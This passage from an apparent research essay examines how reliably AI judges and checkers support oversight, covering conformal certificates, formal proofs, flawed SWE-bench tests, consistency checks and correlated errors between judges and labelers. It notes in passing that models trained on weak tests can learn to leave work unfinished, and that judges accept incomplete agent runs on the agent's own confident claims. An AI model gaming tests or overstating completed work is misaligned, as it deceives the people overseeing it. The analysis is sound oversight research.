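$$\frac{1 + \text{failures}(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 300 solutions and $\alpha = 0.05$, this allows 14 failures. The proof relies on the fact that raising the threshold can only lengthen the kept part, so any error already in it remains. Each solution therefore has a lowest threshold at which it fails. If a new solution fails at the chosen threshold, it is among the 15 of the 301 solutions that fail at the lowest thresholds. By exchangeability, the new solution is equally likely to have any place in that order, so it fails with probability at most 15/301, just under 5%.

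Like the guarantee in *SCOPE*, this one holds on average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. Jung and colleagues' bound with $\delta = 0.1$ would allow only 9 failures in 300. The 5% is also a share of all solutions, most of which have no errors. Across the two main datasets, 402 of 2,819 solutions contained an error. A 5% failure rate would mean about 141 failures, so the kept part could still contain an error in roughly a third of the flawed solutions.

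At $\alpha = 0.05$, the method kept 97.2% of steps in arithmetic problems and 81.6% in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accepting or rejecting whole solutions with the same scores kept 95.8% and 77.9%. Giving the kept part to another model for repair produced more correct final answers than the best alternative in five of eight tests, by up to 5.5 percentage points. For Llama 3.1, it did worse on both datasets. Cheung and colleagues found that failure rates tended to be higher for the longest solutions and for harder problems.

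The labels for these datasets have quite different origins:

| Method and data | Source of the reference verdict | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, four question sets | Answer key; a language model compares it with the answer | Supplied the facts in the keys |
| Cheung and colleagues, arithmetic | Program checks plus a stronger AI judge | None for individual steps |
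| Cheung and colleagues, GSM8K | A stronger AI judge | None for individual steps |
| Cheung and colleagues, PRM800K | Human labels | Labeled the steps |

The arithmetic labels come closest to a mechanical check. On GSM8K, the certificate guarantees agreement with another AI judge, so its reliability is limited by that judge's mistakes instead of human mistakes. Nobody has reported a human audit of how often the labels in these two datasets are wrong. Cheung and colleagues state that errors in the procedure that produced the labels carry over to their guarantee. Neither paper tests a certificate beyond human ability, since people can check the great majority of these answers and steps.

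### What a proof verifier leaves to people

Mechanical checkers work best on formal proofs. A verifier accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, and mistakes in the verifier are rare. But the verifier checks only the proof of the formal statement, so a person has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended claim.

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, but requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and a verifier would rightly accept a proof that it does. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

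This leaves people with much less to judge. A proof may run to hundreds of pages while the theorem and its definitions fill one, so a mathematician who couldn't check the proof may well be able to check the statement. If the verifier is wrong about the intended claim on 2% of the items it accepts, and the judge disagrees with the verifier on 5% of them, the judge is wrong about the intended claim on 3% to 7%. The verifier's error rate could be much higher, and harder to estimate, for claims that need long chains of new definitions.

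Much of mathematics has no formal version. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. According to *The Next Web*, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

Manuscripts that have formal proofs may not be exchangeable with those that don't, because some kinds of mathematics are easier to formalize. A guarantee for a judge calibrated on the first group may therefore not hold on the second. The calibration set would also contain only true theorems, so a judge that called every manuscript correct would agree with all the labels and be certified with full coverage.

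The developer would also need false results, such as claims with a formal disproof or proofs with planted errors. A failed attempt at formalization doesn't show that a result is false, since the result may be true but hard to formalize. A formal proof of a theorem also doesn't show that the manuscript's own argument is sound, because the formal proof may use a different argument.

### Errors in test suites

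Software tests are a weaker check, because they cover only some inputs and often check for behavior that the task description doesn't specify. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, widely used to compare AI models. A model receives a description of a problem and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes all the hidden tests. Three software experts reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024.

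OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with another function name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond the problem description, as when a description covered only one of the three bugs tested.

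OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. If all the other problems were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500. Like the answer-key audits that covered only a model's failures, this audit tends to miss problems whose tests pass a fix that doesn't work.

OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. A judge that has memorized the official fix could grade new fixes by comparing them with it, and its agreement with the tests would then overstate how well it judges unfamiliar code.

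In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, published in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

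This audit also found tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%. Such tests are especially risky for oversight because a model trained to pass them can learn to leave work unfinished.

If a task is broken so that its tests reject every submission, the verdicts on incorrect submissions are still right. The label error on that task is therefore the share of submissions that are correct, which might be 20% for a weak model and 80% for a strong one. So a test suite's label error can rise as models improve, even if the tests stay the same.

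Finding many of these errors required people, so a checker still depends on human judgment. But once engineers have repaired the tests for a task, the tests can grade any number of submissions. This is an advantage over labeling each output, provided that the engineers can tell what the tests should require.

### When the checkable task stands in for another

Many of the outputs that developers most want to oversee have no mechanical check. A developer could certify the judge on a related task that has one. For example, a judge certified on mathematical proofs might also be able to judge research arguments, such as an argument that a new AI system is safe. Both tasks involve following a long argument and finding the step that fails.

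The certificate supports this use only if success at judging proofs indicates success at judging research arguments, that relationship lasts once the judge is in use, and the judge continues to judge proofs as well as it did during calibration.

Suppose the judge catches 95% of the flaws in proofs. In research arguments, 30% of the flaws are inferences that don't follow, and the judge catches 95% of those too. The other 70% concern evidence, such as an unrepresentative experiment or a measurement that doesn't capture what it should. Proofs have no such flaws, and the judge catches only 40% of them. Overall, it catches

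$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.565$$

or about 57% of the flaws in research arguments. Its skill at proofs carried over perfectly, but most of the target task requires something else.

Now suppose developers train models to write research arguments that the judge approves. The models learn to avoid faulty inferences, which the judge nearly always catches, and the remaining flaws are in the evidence. The judge's catch rate falls to 40% on research arguments but stays at 95% on proofs. The relationship between the two catch rates has changed, and continued testing on proofs would not reveal it.

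Performance on proofs can also decline, for instance if the developer updates the judge or the proofs become longer. This failure is the easiest to detect because the developer can keep sending a random sample of new proofs to the verifier and recalibrate if agreement drops.

It is harder to test whether skill at proofs indicates skill at research arguments, because nobody can reliably judge the hardest arguments. Completed research can provide some evidence, if judges that are better at proofs are also better at predicting which research claims later held up. Even then, the best judge might miss nearly half of the flaws.

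A better approach is to make the calibration task more like the target task. Research arguments often imply predictions that an experiment can settle. For example, an argument that a training method makes models more honest should imply how they will behave in a test nobody has run yet. A judge calibrated on such predictions is calibrated on part of the target task. But this doesn't help with conclusions that no safe experiment can settle, such as whether a system is scheming.

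### Contradictions as evidence of error

It is sometimes possible to show that a judge or forecaster is wrong without any reference verdict. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for answers that contradict each other. They use rules of the form

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

Here $P$ is a human-verifiable relation between questions, $f$ is the model, and $Q$ is a relation that the true answers must satisfy whenever $P$ holds.

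Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup, a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first. At least one of the forecasts is therefore off by 5 points or more. We can tell this without knowing Argentina's real chances, but we can't tell which forecast is wrong.

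The model would have passed if it had answered 50% and 60%, but also if it had answered 1% and 99%. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes this check. It also passes if we ask for the probability that an event won't happen, rephrase the question or apply Bayes' rule, yet its forecasts are worthless. Similarly, a judge that predicts human beliefs can pass any check that those beliefs satisfy.

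Consistency checks can test an extrapolated certificate on outputs that nobody can label. Suppose a developer certifies a judge on easy proofs and claims that its error rate on superhuman ones is at most 5%. The developer then gives the judge pairs of proofs, one for a statement and one for its negation. If the judge accepts both proofs in 14% of the pairs, at least one verdict in each of those pairs is false, so at least 7% of all its verdicts on these proofs are false. This refutes the developer's claim for proofs of this kind. People only have to recognize that the two statements contradict each other.

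Fluri and colleagues found such errors in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game. Yet across 200,000 such positions, doing so shifted the program's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An algorithm that deliberately searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling.

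They also found that repairing one kind of contradiction can leave others in place. A prompt that made GPT-4 consider each question together with its negation reduced strong contradictions between the two from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but strong contradictions between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-4 is obsolete, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Training an 8-billion-parameter model as a forecaster reduced most kinds of contradiction but made consistency under negation worse in some respects.

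Newer models contradict themselves less on some tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two measures, which cover outcomes that imply or exclude one another. Yuan and colleagues still found many contradictions in GPT-5.1's forecasts. They asked about each related event separately, which probably produces more contradictions than asking about all the outcomes of one event together.

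They then trained a smaller model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind each one. This reduced the measured contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Another language model, with no special training for the task, removed every measured contradiction, but its forecasts had a Brier score 4% worse than the originals.

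## Whether judges repeat their labelers' mistakes

Much of the dispute comes down to one number, the share of false human labels that the judge rejects. Call it $\beta$. With $d$ as the disagreement rate and $e$ as the label error on accepted items, the formula for the judge's errors becomes

$$\text{judge error} = d + e\,(1-2\beta)$$

Suppose a judge disagrees with 10% of labels and 8% of the labels are false. If it rejects 90% of the false labels, it is wrong on 3.6% of items. If it rejects half of them, it is wrong on 10%, the same as its disagreement rate. If it rejects only 10% of them, it is wrong on 16.4%. The agreement certificate is the same in all three cases.

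Some papers assume an answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) states, without measuring it, that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations "inevitably inherit" the labelers' biases. In their method for certifying superhuman classifiers, Xu and colleagues assume the opposite, that corrections are at least as common as repeated mistakes.

### Counting the false labels that a judge repeats

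Measuring $\beta$ requires an ordinary human label, a more reliable reference label and the judge's verdict for every item. Published data with all three are hard to find for current AI judges, because most evaluations treat their human labels as correct.

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues allows a rough count of how often a model repeated an answer key's mistakes, though the model was answering questions, not judging answers. Before the auditors repaired CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol matched the key on about 30 of its 50 questions. Only 20 questions were sound, so at least 10 of the matches were on faulty questions. If the model's results on the sound questions stayed the same, its score of 87.2% after the repairs implies that at most 17 matches were on faulty questions. It therefore matched the original key on 35% to 56% of the faulty questions. It probably repeated a smaller share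 of the false answers, because some of the faulty questions were only ambiguous and the model may have guessed what the author meant.

The closest study of actual judges is *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Sun and colleagues collected runs in which AI agents operated a computer or phone, for instance to edit a spreadsheet, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Three annotators labeled each run independently. They were unanimous on 75% of the 1,128 runs, and two senior reviewers together decided the rest. After discarding 109 runs with quality problems, the researchers tested 27 judges on the remaining 1,019.

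Each split vote includes at least one false label, so at least 6% to 8% of the individual labels were false, depending on how many discarded runs had split votes. The study collected ordinary labels, a better reference and judges' verdicts for the same runs, but it doesn't report how often the judges repeated the false labels.

Its hard subset has 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators disagreed, and 70% of the 284 are failures. If a labeler marks a failed run as a success, a judge rejects that false label exactly when it catches the failure. The share of failures that a judge catches is therefore an estimate of $\beta$, provided that the labelers' mistakes occur on similar runs.

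| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Hard failures caught | Hard successes recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 50.0% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 45.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 77.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 2.5% | 97.7% |

Nine of the 27 judges caught more than half of the hard failures, and 17 caught fewer than half. Four of those nine did so partly by being strict, since they recognized fewer than half of the hard successes.

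Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge, was right on about 70% of hard runs whether the agent had failed or succeeded. It would therefore probably reject about 70% of false labels, whether they wrongly pass or wrongly fail a run. That is well above half, but below the roughly 90% expected if its mistakes were unrelated to people's. Many cheaper judges would repeat most of the labels that wrongly pass a failed run.

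These estimates could be too low, because Sun and colleagues built the subset to be difficult and to expose judges that accept failures too easily. They could also be too high for the worst labels. On many of these runs, only one of the three annotators was wrong. If all three misjudged a run, the judge might well misjudge it too. Unanimous verdicts mostly became final without further review. When the senior reviewers rechecked 373 candidates for the hard subset, they corrected 18 labels.

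In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task as complete. They seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5% to 7%. A confident closing claim could mislead a hurried person in the same way, but Sun and colleagues didn't test what misled the annotators.

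### Errors that models have in common

There is more evidence that AI models share mistakes with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often. More accurate models did too, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

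Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern among recent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the reference answer in 91% to 93% of comparisons on RewardBench, a test set for judges. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with about 0.2 among weaker open models. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities over a fixed set of answers. On the items where Jev was most confident and differed from the human label, the language models gave Jev's answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

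All of these studies count an error whenever a model differs from a reference label. If the label is false and several judges correctly reject it, the studies count their correct answers as a shared error. Suppose that 4% of labels are false, and that each judge is wrong on 4% of items, independently of the others. Measured against the labels, each judge has an error rate of 7.7%, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.46, even though their actual mistakes are uncorrelated.

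A few percent of false labels could therefore account for much of the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among the strongest judges. They tested the effect of label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But the judges in that test were weak, wrong on over a third of items, so a few more false labels made little difference. For judges that are wrong on 8% of items, false labels can make up half of the apparent errors.

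Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that label noise and a difference in rating conventions could each explain part of their result. On all seven of their datasets with graded scales, judges agreed with each other more than with people. On essays by English learners, weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people. Jev and the language models gave lower scores than the human raters on six of the seven datasets. If the judges had simply copied people's habits, they would have matched the human scores more closely.

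A judge's own knowledge also limits what it can correct. In a 2025 paper on this problem, whose data is in Hugging Face's *No Free Labels* collection, people marked 1,200 language model answers, including answers to a new set of finance questions. Judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, according to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, *Enterprise AI Analysis*. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, raise the same doubt about tasks that need expert knowledge.

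Overall agreement can stay high despite this weakness if such questions are a small share of the test. If the labelers are experts, most of the judge's mistakes show up as disagreements, so the developer can find them by reporting agreement on these questions separately. But if the labelers don't know the answers either, many of the judge's mistakes will match theirs.

The summary also reports that the judge agreed with people much more when it received a good reference answer written by a person. This is a sensible remedy, but a judge that grades answers against a reference will usually repeat the reference's mistakes.

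### Effects on panels and escalation

Mistakes that judges share with each other have different consequences from mistakes that they share with people:

| Who is wrong on an item | Agreement certificate | Vote of several judges | Escalation to a stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several judges, while the label is true | Counts a disagreement | Usually wrong | The stronger judge is often wrong too |
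| One judge and the label | Counts an agreement | Usually right, but counts as a disagreement | Helps only if the first judge abstains |
| Several judges and the label | Counts an agreement | Usually wrong, but counts as an agreement | Rarely helps |

In the first row, the certificate works as intended, though coverage is lower and adding judges helps little. The ceiling argument is about the other two rows. We can't use evidence that judges make the same mistakes to tell which row an item belongs to unless we also know whether its label is true.

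Majority voting helps panels of judges much less than it would if their errors were independent. Three judges with 92% accuracy and independent errors would reach a correct majority vote on about 98% of items. The majority vote of the three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested matched the reference on 93.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the same judges averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%, while independent errors would have raised it to about 80%. Among the judges of computer-use runs, a vote of the top three scored only about one point higher than the best judge alone.

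Sun and colleagues also calculate that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs. But with only two possible verdicts, a pool with one very lenient and one very strict judge will nearly always contain the right answer, and the votes don't show which judge gave it.

Escalation has the same limitation, because it improves accuracy only where the second judge is right and the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that kept Jev's confident verdicts and passed the others to a language model. This mainly saved money. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. With more expensive models as the second judge, the largest gain was 1.7 points.

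Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors less alike but doesn't necessarily make their combined verdict more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open ones. They estimated that this panel held as much information as 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. But the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate on RewardBench, with 91.5% of items correct.

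### When judges agree with people more than people do

In Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, some judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

Three annotators and 54 language models scored the same 1,994 answers by comparing each with a reference answer. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.801. Four models agreed with the annotators more, on average, than the annotators agreed with each other, and were labeled "super-consistent".

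The margins are small. The highest kappa was 0.813, and the cutoff for the label depends on the spread among only three pairs of annotators. GPT-4.5 missed the cutoff with 0.806, while another model passed with 0.804. No model would have passed a slightly stricter cutoff. Still, the pattern is plausible. Han and colleagues suggest that a judge that passes the cutoff may be more reliable than a single person, or it may follow the majority view and miss legitimate reasons for disagreement.

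The first reading is that the judge is less noisy than the annotators. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, each annotator independently differs from the group's usual answer on 10% of items, and the judge on 2%. Two annotators then agree on 82% of items, while the judge agrees with each annotator on 88%. If the usual answer is always true, the judge is right on 98% of items.

The other reading is that the judge shares the group's bias. If the group's usual answer is false on 10% of items, the agreement rates stay the same, but the judge's accuracy falls to 88%. Both readings can be true at once, because this judge repeats nearly all of the group's misconceptions but is still more accurate than the individual annotators, who are right on 82% of items.

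A judge can exceed human agreement without assessing the content. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets contains answers to everyday questions by ChatGPT and Reddit users. Individual raters matched the average of the other raters on 55.4% of items. A rule based only on who wrote the answer matched the human label on 68.1%, and no judge's agreement rate differed significantly from the rule's. The two percentages use slightly different targets, but they show that high agreement may reflect a shared preference for one source or style.

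To tell the two readings apart, researchers need items where a better reference shows that the majority is wrong. On those items, a judge that is merely less noisy will usually reject the majority's answer, while a judge with the same bias will usually repeat it. Han and colleagues suggest similar tests, using synthetic items with unambiguous answers and panels of domain experts.

In their full results, several more recent models agreed with people less than older ones did. Llama 3 70B reached a kappa of 0.811, Claude Sonnet 4 0.768 and GPT-5-chat 0.720. The newer models may have rejected more of the annotators' mistakes, or they may have used the partial-credit score differently. An expert review of the answers on which GPT-5-chat and the annotators differed would help decide between these explanations.

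### An experiment for one domain

Computer-use tasks would suit a decisive experiment, because a program can often check the result. Researchers would write new tasks, such as changing a spreadsheet, and pair each with a script that inspects the resulting files. Agents would attempt the tasks, and the researchers would sample at random from the runs the judge is meant to grade, because selecting only runs on which people or judges disagree would miss the errors they share.

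Each run needs verdicts from three sources:

| Source | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | Three annotators watch the run separately, under normal time limits |
| Reference | The script inspects the final files, and senior reviewers audit a random sample of its verdicts |
| Judge | The model reads the record of the run without seeing the labels or the script's result |

One annotator, chosen at random, supplies the human label. The other two annotators' labels show whether a false label is an individual slip or a mistake that all three made.

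The precision of the estimate of $\beta$ depends on the number of false labels, not the total number of runs. With 400 false labels, the 95% confidence interval extends about five percentage points either way. If 15% of labels are false, collecting 400 false ones takes about 2,700 runs. But a certificate covers only the runs the judge accepts, and labels on those may be more accurate. If the judge accepts 60% of runs and 8% of the labels on those are false, collecting 400 takes about 8,300 runs. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours of human work on about 1,100 runs, so 8,300 runs could take several thousand hours.

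The result supports those who rely on certificates in this domain if the whole interval for accepted runs lies above one half, and the critics if it lies below. The researchers should also compare $\beta$ with the judge's accuracy on correctly labeled runs. If the judge is right on 92% of those but rejects only 70% of false labels, it shares some of the labelers' mistakes but corrects most of them.

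The overall figure could mislead if most false labels are slips. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of 350 individual slips but only 20% of 50 false labels on which all three annotators agreed. Overall, $\beta$ is 81%, although the judge repeats 80% of the unanimous mistakes. These mistakes matter more for superhuman outputs because adding labelers doesn't remove them. The researchers should continue until they have at least 100 unanimous false labels, and report $\beta$ for them separately.

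To test whether training on human labels causes the problem, the researchers could also measure $\beta$ for one model before and after fine-tuning it on these annotators' verdicts, using new runs for the second test. If judges inherit their labelers' mistakes through training, $\beta$ should fall. In a related test, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models as judges by reinforcement learning. The correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this training did not make their errors more alike. The test did not measure whether the judges' errors moved closer to those of people.
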